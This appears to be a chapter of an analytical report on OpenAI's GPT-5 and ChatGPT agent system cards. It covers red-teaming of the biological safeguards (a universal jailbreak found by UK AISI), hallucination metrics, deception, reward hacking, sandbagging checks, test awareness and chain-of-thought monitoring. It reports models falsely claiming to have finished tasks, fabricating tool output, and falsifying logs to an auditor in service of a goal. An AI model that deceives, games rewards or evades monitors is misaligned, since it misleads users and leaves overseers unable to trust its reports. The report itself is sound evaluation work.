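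FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring system, though using it made the model's answers considerably worse. It did not find a method that got past every layer and still produced good answers.

UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable. The monitor flagged the output from most of them, but one got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching that vulnerability when it published the GPT-5 system card on the day of release. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the attack in practice would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

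These results show that the monitors gave more protection than the training did, and that skilled testers could still get past the whole system. They are not a reliable basis for ranking the two products, because the testers, hours and levels of access differed.

### Whether bans and repairs would work

Since a skilled attacker can sometimes get past the filters, OpenAI relies heavily on identifying and banning attackers. To test this during the agent's red-teaming, it ran two days of the testers' conversations through its enforcement system. The system put every active tester in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned them all. This is encouraging evidence that OpenAI can catch users who make many suspicious requests in a short time, but someone who asked fewer questions over several months might be harder to notice.

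After the agent's launch, Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, had also said he expected bans to be ineffective because people could use multiple accounts. He considered the weakest part of OpenAI's case to be the assumption that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. OpenAI lists the use of multiple accounts among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. It describes measures to stop banned users from returning but gives no results for them.

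In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI suggests measuring how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak, how quickly human reviewers respond to real cases, and how easily red teamers can create a certain number of accounts without detection. These are only examples of tests it might run, so omitting them did not break the policy. But neither system card gives a figure for any of them, although the safety argument depends on fast repairs and effective bans.

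### Protecting the model from theft

None of these layers would help if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could run a copy without the monitors and train away its refusals. A stolen helpful-only version would not need that training. The framework therefore also requires security controls for High models.

Each system card describes security controls in little more than a paragraph. OpenAI lists access controls, stronger infrastructure, limits on data leaving its systems, monitoring, and teams that deal with intrusions and insider threats. Most of this wording had already appeared in its June post on biology. The framework also calls for regular audits by outside firms and public summaries of important findings. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed description could help an intruder, but OpenAI could have reported whether an auditor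 had checked the controls without revealing how they worked.

Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI does not explicitly claim to meet its own High security standard and does not say which kinds of attacker it can keep out. He guesses that its security was slightly above level 2 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation, but OpenAI published too little for an outsider to make a much better estimate. He thinks level 3 would be appropriate for models of this kind, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them.

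### Why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient

In both system cards, OpenAI makes three claims about its safeguards. The first is that, with them in place, "users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in the threat model. The second is that if dangerous help gets through, OpenAI will detect the user and respond before severe harm occurs. The third is that security controls make it less likely that someone will steal a helpful-only model.

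The first claim is stronger than the evidence. UK AISI had found a way past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, which shows that the filters were not a complete barrier, though not that a user could have completed a weapon. OpenAI is more cautious later in the cards and accepts that people may find unknown universal jailbreaks after release.

It gives three reasons for considering that risk small enough: such jailbreaks will be hard to find, people who look for them may lose their accounts or face the police, and OpenAI expects to find and fix jailbreaks that become public. The red-team results support the first reason, at least for people without inside access. The two-day enforcement test gives some support to the second. The third does not cover an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. OpenAI would have to catch that person through its own monitoring, which the jailbreak might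 also evade.

Before the releases, an OpenAI executive said in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company needed "near perfection" and that human reviewers would have to catch misuse the automated systems missed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) identifies the executive as Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. No single layer came close to that standard in the hardest tests. The combined layers might have, but OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how often they would stop a determined attacker.

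OpenAI also considered several smaller risks. Experts disagree about what to allow on some dual-use topics, so the policy might permit something dangerous, although OpenAI thought it more likely to be too strict. Users might collect dangerous information in small pieces, but OpenAI dismissed this risk based on its novice quiz study. ChatGPT agent's on-screen summary of its work might briefly show forbidden details even when the monitor blocked the final answer, but OpenAI expected these details to be too limited to be of much use.

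SAG reviewed a longer internal report and found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk for both releases. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had given a reasonable outline of its plan and decent evidence that the safeguards were fairly robust, but not a full case that the products were safe. He rated this well above what Google DeepMind and xAI had published. His assessment fits the evidence. The tests show that misuse would usually take considerable skill and effort, but OpenAI's published argument does not show that a capable attacker would be caught in time.

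### How the safeguards held up later

Five weeks after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gave a fuller account of the British tests. UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports since May. In response, OpenAI changed the products, fixed faults in its policy enforcement and retrained some classifiers. Some of the vulnerabilities came from how OpenAI had set up the products, and they let harmful content through without triggering moderation. Tests of the individual monitoring models would not have revealed these faults, which is a good reason to test the complete product as well.

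According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work. By the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The warnings support the argument that OpenAI would notice an attacker. But OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so the exercise did not show how quickly OpenAI would have banned an attacker or whether the attacker could have continued from another account.

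After ChatGPT agent's release, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the British institute's counterpart, found two security flaws in it. In some circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. The flaws did not involve the biological safeguards, so the quick repair is only indirect evidence of how fast OpenAI could fix a biological jailbreak, which might require retraining a model.

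OpenAI kept the same basic design in 2026. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists safer answers to dual-use requests, monitoring, enforcement, expert red-teaming and security controls.

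## How hallucination was measured and reduced

OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as more truthful than its earlier models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and hallucination rates are behavioural evidence. ChatGPT searches the web by default, but many developers use the models without search. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to browse well and to make fewer mistakes when it answers from what it learned in training.

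Depending on the test, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 13% to 88% lower than o3's. The results vary so much partly because OpenAI used different kinds of questions and divided the errors by different totals.

### Errors in everyday conversations

OpenAI ran the models with browsing switched on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access then looked for factual errors in the answers and classed them as major or minor. OpenAI reports the share of factual claims that contain an error of either kind (the claim-level rate) and the share of answers with at least one major error (the response-level rate).

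The hallucination rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's when measured by claim and 78% lower when measured by response. For gpt-5-main, the reductions relative to GPT-4o were 26% and 44%. Because gpt-5-main answers most questions in ChatGPT, the smaller improvement applied to most conversations.

*GPT-5 Is Here*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, gives error rates from OpenAI's charts of 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking and 22% for o3, and 11.6% for gpt-5-main and 20.6% for GPT-4o. The post mistakenly pairs these with the 65% and 26% reductions. A fall from 22% to 4.8% is a 78% reduction, so these rates are for whole responses, while the 65% refers to claims. On this measure, about one in 21 answers from gpt-5-thinking and one in nine from gpt-5-main still contained a major error.

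OpenAI's publicity was also less precise than its system card. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* quotes the company's claim that the reasoning model's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's "to contain a factual error". The measurement covered only major errors, so the share of answers with any error could be higher than 4.8%.

Answer length affects the response-level rate. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of containing a major error, independently of the others. The share of answers with at least one such error is then

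1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% for answers with 5 claims

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2% for answers with 20 claims.

A model could therefore lower its response-level rate by writing less, without becoming more accurate. It could also lower its claim-level rate by adding easy, true statements. Because both rates fell for GPT-5, neither shorter answers nor padding alone can explain the improvement. OpenAI does not report the number of claims per answer, which would show how much length contributed.

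### How far to trust the grader

To check the grading model, OpenAI had people independently judge whether claims it had extracted were correct. They agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in using it.

Agreement of 75% is low for measuring rare errors. If 10% of claims were wrong, a grader that approved every claim would agree with perfect human raters 90% of the time. The figure would be less worrying if OpenAI had chosen difficult claims for the check, but OpenAI does not describe the sample. The check also could not reveal errors in claims the grader failed to extract.

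An imperfect grader can still give a fair comparison between two models. If it misses a fifth of the errors in both models' answers, the relative difference stays the same. If it wrongly flags some correct claims from both, the improvement looks smaller than it is. For example, if the grader flags 2% of correct claims, a true fall in the error rate from 10% to 2% would appear as a fall from 11.8% to about 4%, a reduction of 66% instead of 80%.

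The grader would exaggerate the improvement if it missed a larger share of gpt-5-thinking's errors than of o3's, perhaps because gpt-5-thinking's were subtler. OpenAI could have checked for this by reporting the grader's agreement with human raters separately for each model.

### Long answers, checked claim by claim

OpenAI also used prompts from two public tests, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact's questions, which a language model wrote, ask for detailed answers about specific objects, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. FActScore's prompts ask for biographies of notable people.

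OpenAI used o3 to grade the answers in two steps. The model first listed the relevant factual claims in an answer, writing each as a sentence that made sense alone and leaving out repeats and fiction. OpenAI then divided the list into groups of ten and gave each group to another instance of o3, along with the original question and answer. That instance could make up to three web searches per claim before marking it true, false or unsure. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are incorrect, so claims marked unsure presumably don't count as errors.

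When the tested model had no web access, OpenAI told the grader to ignore statements about what was available online, such as a claim that no reliable information existed on a topic. This avoids penalising a model for not searching when it couldn't, but it leaves out some false statements that a user might believe.

OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. On FActScore without browsing, o3 got 23.5% of claims wrong and GPT-5 got 2.8% wrong, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). With browsing, the rates were 5.7% for o3 and 1.0% for GPT-5, which match those in Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores*.

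The LongFact improvement looks especially large because o3 is the baseline. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in the same month as o3, had hallucination rates of 0.7% on LongFact's concept questions and 1.1% on its object questions, compared with 1.0% and 1.2% for GPT-5, all without browsing. On these questions, GPT-5 mostly corrected a weakness of o3 that GPT-4.1 did not have. GPT-5 did improve on GPT-4.1 in biographies, where GPT-4.1 got 6.7% of claims wrong.

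### Short questions and the option not to answer

The improvement on SimpleQA was much smaller. The test has about four thousand questions with short factual answers, and OpenAI ran it without giving the models web access. OpenAI says the test measures accuracy on attempted answers, but the rates it published are shares of all the questions. The remainder is the share that the model did not answer, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* confirms for the two mini models. The last column below shows wrong answers as a share of the answers each model gave.

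| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The hallucination rate fell six percentage points between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, from 0.46 to 0.40. Training achieved this mostly by making the model decline to answer more often, which accounted for about five of those points. Only about one point came from additional correct answers.

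The smaller model shows the same effect more strongly. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered fewer than half the questions and got most of those wrong, yet its hallucination rate of 26% was lower than that of gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI defends declining to answer, arguing that a wrong answer is worse than none and that rankings based on accuracy alone reward guessing. For example, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate, however, rewards not answering, since a model that never answered would score zero.

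### ChatGPT agent did worse than o3

ChatGPT agent can always browse, so OpenAI compared it with a version of o3 that could also browse. The agent's hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 0.079, against 0.046 for o3. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the rates were 0.043 and 0.024. The agent's rates were more than 70% higher on both tests, though the differences were only 3.3 and 1.9 percentage points.

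OpenAI partly blamed its own grading for the SimpleQA result. Staff reviewed the answers and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, including places where Wikipedia might be wrong. This explanation is plausible, since a model can lose marks for a correct answer when the key is wrong.

It would take many such cases to close the gap. On about four thousand questions, the agent gave roughly 316 wrong answers and o3 roughly 184, a difference of 132 that is far too large to be chance. Even if the answer key were right about all of o3's errors, it would have to be wrong on more than 40% of the agent's supposed errors for the models to be level. OpenAI did not publish a count of such cases, and it offered no similar explanation for PersonQA.

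On SimpleQA, browsing reduced hallucination much more than changing the model did. Web access cut o3's hallucination rate from 46% to 4.6%. Without web access, replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking reduced the rate by only 13%.

### Health questions

To measure hallucination in health conversations, OpenAI used difficult conversations from HealthBench that at least two physicians had validated. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and a grader checks each answer against criteria written for that conversation. The hallucination rate is an average over the relevant checks, not a share of factual claims.

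Weights & Biases reports that the hallucination rate fell eightfold, from 12.9% for o3 to 1.6% for gpt-5-thinking. It gives rates of 15.8% for GPT-4o and 3.6% for GPT-5 without thinking. OpenAI reports a more than eightfold improvement over o3 in handling potentially urgent situations. It also no longer detected any failures by gpt-5-thinking to adjust for local conditions, such as differences in access to care. These two OpenAI results mainly concern missing or unsuitable advice, which can harm a patient even if every statement is true.

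Answers that avoided false statements could still be incomplete. On the full hard subset of HealthBench, gpt-5-thinking scored 46.2%, up from 31.6% for o3 but still well short of meeting all the criteria.

The GPT-5 card gives no hallucination rate for biological laboratory questions, and health is the closest subject for which OpenAI gives one. OpenAI's biology tests measure how often the models were right, but a low score could come from confident mistakes or from refusals and admissions of ignorance, so the tests can't show whether gpt-5-thinking was less likely than o3 to invent a step in a protocol.

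### Why the results differ so much

The table compares o3 and gpt-5-thinking on the tests for which both absolute rates are available.

| Test | Browsing | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations, answers with a major error | On | 22.0% | 4.8% | 17.2 | 78% |
| LongFact concepts, claims | On | 4.5% | 0.7% | 3.8 | 84% |
| LongFact concepts, claims | Off | 5.2% | 1.0% | 4.2 | 81% |
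| LongFact objects, claims | On | 5.1% | 0.8% | 4.3 | 84% |
| LongFact objects, claims | Off | 6.8% | 1.2% | 5.6 | 82% |
| FActScore, claims | On | 5.7% | 1.0% | 4.7 | 82% |
| FActScore, claims | Off | 23.5% | 2.8% | 20.7 | 88% |
| SimpleQA, questions | Off | 46% | 40% | 6 | 13% |

A relative fall in errors means little without the starting rate. On LongFact's concept questions with browsing, an 84% fall removed fewer than four errors per hundred claims, because o3 made few to begin with. On SimpleQA, a 13% fall removed six errors per hundred questions. GPT-5's improvement on SimpleQA was therefore smaller in relative terms but larger in percentage points.

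The type of question probably explains much of the rest. A model writing a long answer can become more accurate by leaving out details it is unsure of. Each SimpleQA question is about one particular fact, so the model has to recall it, guess or decline to answer. This would explain why a model that had become more cautious, without gaining much knowledge, improved greatly on LongFact and little on SimpleQA.

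### Tests by outsiders

Independent results also depend heavily on the kind of test. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, measures how often a model departs from a text it has been given, which it calls grounded hallucination. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, a reduction of 0.09 percentage points, or about 6%. GPT-4o already did well at sticking to a supplied text, so there was little room to improve.

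GPT-5 did much worse with scientific references. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes a Nature article in which a researcher, Asai, found that GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% wrong. The same article gives LongFact rates that differ slightly from those in OpenAI's post for developers. On people and places without browsing, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-5, 7.9% for o3 and 1.1% for GPT-4o. This supports the view that o3 was an unusually weak baseline on that test.

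*HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had the lowest factual hallucination rate, 25.15%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus at 33.01%, while o3 exceeded 80%. GPT-5's rate was at least 68% lower than o3's, similar to the relative reductions OpenAI reported for everyday conversations. But GPT-5 still hallucinated on about a quarter of the questions, so its large improvement over o3 seems to carry over to other settings better than its low absolute rates do.

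### How OpenAI reported hallucination later

In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, OpenAI kept both measures of hallucination in everyday conversations. It also sorted prompts into five subjects, including law, finance and current events, and reported that the new reasoning model's hallucination rate with browsing was below 1% in each.

Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives the overall figures:

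| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on par with" its predecessors "(or slightly better)." Aigazine's headline is based on the same data. When claim-level rates are this low, a drop of less than one percentage point can be a large relative fall. The fall also looks larger when GPT-5.2 is compared with GPT-5.1, which had done worse than GPT-5.

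The response-level hallucination rate for GPT-5's reasoning model was 4.8% in August and 7.3% in December. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the model itself between the two tests. GPT-5.2's rate of 5.8% is higher than GPT-5's August figure, but GPT-5.2 did better when OpenAI tested both models together. Readers need absolute rates to interpret a relative fall, but they can't safely compare those rates across system cards.

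Other figures have no clear denominator. stephenvantran (2025), in *GPT‑5.2*, repeats averages that Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. The post calls them only hallucination rates. They appear to have been measured without browsing, and they are probably shares of answers, since they are far higher than the claim-level rates.

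OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) leaves hallucination out of its baseline safety tests, though it still reports HealthBench scores. The GPT-5.5 card covers hallucination again under the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", and the *GPT-5.6* system card has the same heading.

Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the fast model, which became ChatGPT's default, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance.

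Flagged conversations are useful because they contain mistakes that real users noticed, but they leave out errors that nobody noticed, which may be more dangerous. If the flagged mistakes came mostly from older models, the test also overrepresents questions those models get wrong, so a new model with different weaknesses would look better even if it made just as many errors overall.

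## How deception was measured and reduced

OpenAI measured hallucination by checking a model's statements against the facts, and deception by comparing them with the model's reasoning and actions. The GPT-5 card defines deception as a user-facing answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. By this definition, a confident answer is deceptive if the model's reasoning contains serious doubts about it, even if the answer turns out to be right. If a model repeats a common mistake with no sign of doubt, that counts as hallucination but not deception. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, so a high deception rate does not show that a model has a hidden aim.

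o3 had a known problem with deception. It sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't, reported unfinished tasks as complete, or made up past experiences. The fake program output that SecureBio caught ChatGPT agent presenting as real was a failure of the same kind.

### How training can reward a false answer

A model may pick up some deceptive habits from its initial training text. OpenAI thinks models can also learn them during reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader accepts a false claim of success, training makes the model more likely to make such claims again.

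A simple model shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a task is impossible. An honest report of failure earns a reward of *h*. A false claim of success earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share *q* of false claims, each one earns 1 − *q* on average, and training favours lying whenever

1 − *q* > *h*.

If a grader catches 95% of false claims, a false claim earns an average reward of only 0.05. That still leaves a small incentive to make false claims if admitting failure earns nothing. If the reward for admitting failure, *h*, were 0.2, honesty would be the better choice.

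To reduce deception, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not complete them. Because OpenAI had set up the obstacles, it knew in advance which claims of success would be false.

The training covered three situations in which earlier models had often been deceptive. In coding tasks, the model lacked something essential, such as network access, or the job was too large to finish. In tasks that required a tool such as a web browser, OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return error codes. In other tasks, OpenAI removed something the request depended on, such as the image in a question about an image.

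This kind of training could also teach a model to give up on hard but possible tasks. OpenAI does not report how often gpt-5-thinking gave up on such tasks.

### Results on impossible tasks

OpenAI then tested gpt-5-thinking and o3 on similar problems. To test how they handled missing images, it deleted all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It also used AbstentionBench, a public test of whether a model declines to answer questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details. The score is recall, the share of such questions the model declined to answer, so higher is better.

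| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, deception rate | 0.47 | 0.17 | 64% |
| Broken browsing tools, deception rate | 0.61 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Missing images, deception rate | 0.87 | 0.09 | 90% |
| AbstentionBench, recall | 0.44 | 0.53 | 16% |

On coding tasks, gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle, but it still gave a deceptive answer in about one in six tasks.

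The three largest improvements are on tests that closely match the training. OpenAI trained the model on blocked coding tasks, broken tools and missing inputs, and then tested it on all three. OpenAI does not explain how it kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. Even if they were completely separate, good results would show only that the model had learned to recognise these situations, and it might still be dishonest in others.

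Of the four tests, AbstentionBench least resembles the training, although it too includes questions with missing details, and it shows the smallest improvement. gpt-5-thinking answered 47% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 56% for o3. Recall does not penalize a model for declining questions that have an answer, so a model could raise its score by declining more often.

### Monitoring the reasoning behind real conversations

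Users rarely give a model impossible tasks on purpose, so OpenAI also looked for deception in conversations representative of real use. It used a chain-of-thought monitor, a second model that reads the first model's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. For example, the monitor can flag an answer that cites search results when the reasoning, which the user never sees, shows that the search failed.

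The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with about 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. The rate was lower for gpt-5-thinking in every category of deception, from minor to more worrying, except leaving out citations that the system prompt required. In many of those cases, the model had no relevant source to cite. OpenAI called it "concerning" that its models might still deceive users in a small fraction of interactions.

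The method needs written reasoning, which gpt-5-main does not produce. OpenAI acknowledges that non-reasoning models may have similar problems that are much harder to study. It does not report a deception rate for gpt-5-main, the model that answers most questions in ChatGPT.

OpenAI checked the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. It estimated that 81% of flagged conversations were deceptive (precision) and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones (recall). It is tempting to use these numbers to correct the rates from ordinary use:

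gpt-5-thinking: 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

o3: 4.8% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 4.6%.

This is a mistake, because precision depends on how common deception is in the conversations. The same smoke alarm, which goes off during one in a hundred ordinary dinners, will usually be right in a building with frequent fires and almost never right in one where fires are rare.

The published numbers suggest that the internal set was unlike ordinary traffic. If half of its conversations were deceptive, 84% recall and 81% precision would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 20% of ordinary conversations, but it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. So either fewer than about 10% of the internal set's conversations were deceptive, or its honest conversations were unusually easy to mistake for deceptive ones.

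A better correction uses the false-positive rate, the share of honest answers that the monitor flags. With a flag rate of *F*, a recall of *r* and a false-positive rate of *f*, the true deception rate is

(*F* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

OpenAI does not publish *f* for ordinary traffic. The table shows what different values would mean if recall were 84% for both models.

| False-positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | Fall | Precision, o3 | Precision, gpt-5-thinking |
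|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 71% | 80% | 53% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 96% | 60% | 5% |

False alarms therefore make the improvement look smaller than it is, as long as they are equally common for both models. But if gpt-5-thinking's deception left fewer traces in its reasoning than o3's, the monitor would miss more of it, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. Even with no false alarms, recall would have to be 84% for o3 and only about 37% for gpt-5-thinking to cancel the whole improvement. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still reduce the real improvement.

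### Apollo Research's tests

Apollo Research, an evaluation company, designed tests to provoke deception and ran them on gpt-5-thinking. There were 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments and over 4,600 samples. According to OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking acted covertly or deceptively in about 4% of runs, o3 in 8% and the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking in 28%. These rates don't predict how often a model deceives ordinary users, because the tests were meant to provoke deception.

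Apollo Research's later post, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, gives lower average deception rates of 2.46% for GPT-5, 5.12% for o3 and 28.36% for the helpful-only version. Apollo had adopted a stricter definition of covert action in one environment, an impossible coding task, which cut the rate there from 57% to 2.1%. The absolute rates evidently depend heavily on what counts as deception, but GPT-5's rate is about half of o3's under either definition.

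The Log Falsification evaluation goes against the average. The model has one tool for taking measurements and another for reporting them to an auditor, and an honest report may lead regulators to shut the organisation down. Apollo Research ran the test with a goal in the system prompt, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and again with a stronger version saying that only this goal mattered.

| False values reported | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, helpful-only |
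|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal | 0% | 3% | 93% |
| Strong goal | 1% | 21% | 99% |

Here GPT-5 was much more deceptive than o3. With the strong goal, it usually stood by the false figure when the auditor questioned it, and did so in 18% of all runs. In its reasoning, it often cited the goal's wording as a reason to override its usual honesty. With the ordinary goal, its excuses were stranger. In one run, it invented a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it.

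OpenAI trained the model to admit when it could not complete a task. In Log Falsification, the model could easily report the true measurement but had a reason not to. The result suggests that training a model to admit failure does not reliably make it honest when honesty would defeat a goal someone has given it.

The helpful-only version's scores suggest that much of GPT-5's honesty came from training that this version lacked, or whose effects its extra training had weakened. By training a model to stop refusing, OpenAI may also teach it to put the user's goal ahead of everything else.

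### METR's search for sandbagging

The evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks assessing whether gpt-5-thinking was capable enough to be dangerous if it acted on its own. A model that deliberately underperformed, known as sandbagging, could make such an assessment useless, so METR also looked for signs of this. METR could see gpt-5-thinking's reasoning for 789 runs. It used a monitor based on o4-mini to review them and found no clear evidence of sandbagging.

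If the monitor could catch every case, finding none in 789 runs would put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But METR did not know how many cases the monitor would miss, had not taken rigorous countermeasures, and acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could undermine such tests.

According to OpenAI's summary, METR tentatively concluded that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly about its capabilities. To fake the results consistently without being detected, the model would have needed an unlikely jump in ability or in its capacity to hide its reasoning. METR relied partly on OpenAI to rule out such a jump. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR could not check these assurances independently,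 but it would have been less confident without them.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the review of GPT-5's reasoning "detected many cases of the model cheating". This cheating was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. METR found separately that models often recognise that such shortcuts go against the user's wishes and take them anyway. A model can cheat to raise its score without sandbagging, which means deliberately lowering it, so METR's results on sandbagging provide little evidence about other kinds of dishonesty.

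### Awareness of being tested

Both outside evaluators found that gpt-5-thinking sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. METR saw the model change its approach depending on the kind of test. In one run it correctly named METR and the exact task, but in others it guessed wrong.

Apollo Research found grader awareness in 48.0% of samples, meaning that the model reasoned about what a task was for and what behaviour would earn a reward. It found alignment-evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised a test of honesty or ethics, in 14.4%.

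The reported fall in deception could be larger than the fall in ordinary use. This would happen if gpt-5-thinking recognised tests more often than o3 and deceived less when it did.

The GPT-5 card contained some evidence for this worry. Awareness of being tested was less common in the runs where the model acted covertly, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model partly adjusted its behaviour when it recognised a test. Apollo Research later withdrew that interpretation. With better graders, it still found a weak negative correlation between awareness and covert action across 3,110 samples (*r* = −0.051, *p* = 0.004), but differences between the environments explained it.

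An invented example shows how this can happen. In each environment below, aware and unaware runs are equally likely to be deceptive.

| Environment | Aware runs | Deceptive | Unaware runs | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 (2%) | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| B | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Both | 60 | 3 (5%) | 140 | 19 (14%) |

Combining the two environments makes awareness of being tested appear to prevent deception, but the pattern arises because environment B is more tempting and less obviously a test. In one of Apollo Research's real environments, the correlation was positive (*r* = 0.271), possibly because the model reasoned more about the ethical conflict in runs where it later broke the rule.

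The awareness that the model put into words is too rare to account for the whole improvement over o3. Suppose GPT-5 never deceived in the 14.4% of samples with alignment-evaluation awareness. Treating all the samples as one pool, its rate in the others would be about

2.46% / (1 − 0.144) ≈ 2.9%,

which is still well below o3's 5.12%. Grader awareness was much more common, but it appeared in 72.4% of covert samples, so it clearly did not stop the model from deceiving.

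A model may also recognise and respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, which is harder to detect because counting its written remarks would miss it. Apollo Research therefore could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in the tests than it would elsewhere. To find out, Apollo proposed making the test environments more or less obviously artificial, or adding and removing thoughts about testing in the model's reasoning, to see whether its behaviour changed.

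This objection applies less to OpenAI's monitoring of realistic conversations, because an ordinary request for help looks much less like a test than a staged audit does. The monitoring found deception 56% less often in gpt-5-thinking than in o3, close to the reduction in Apollo Research's tests. That agreement is the best evidence that gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 in everyday use, if the monitor could read its reasoning as well as it could read o3's.

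### Whether monitors could read the reasoning

OpenAI published evidence on that question on 24 April 2026, in the chapter it added to the GPT-5 card. It had measured monitorability, or how well a monitor can work out safety-relevant facts about a model's behaviour from the model's written reasoning. The tests came from a 2025 suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, testers add a hint to the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the model. In others, the monitor must identify how the model reached its answer or whether the model's work has some property, such as being sabotaged.

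The main score, g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3 on average. Monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. This supports the measured fall in deception from 4.8% to 2.1%, because it makes it less likely that gpt-5-thinking's deception was just harder to detect. The support is indirect, because the later monitoring tests used gpt-5-thinking as the monitor and covered different situations.

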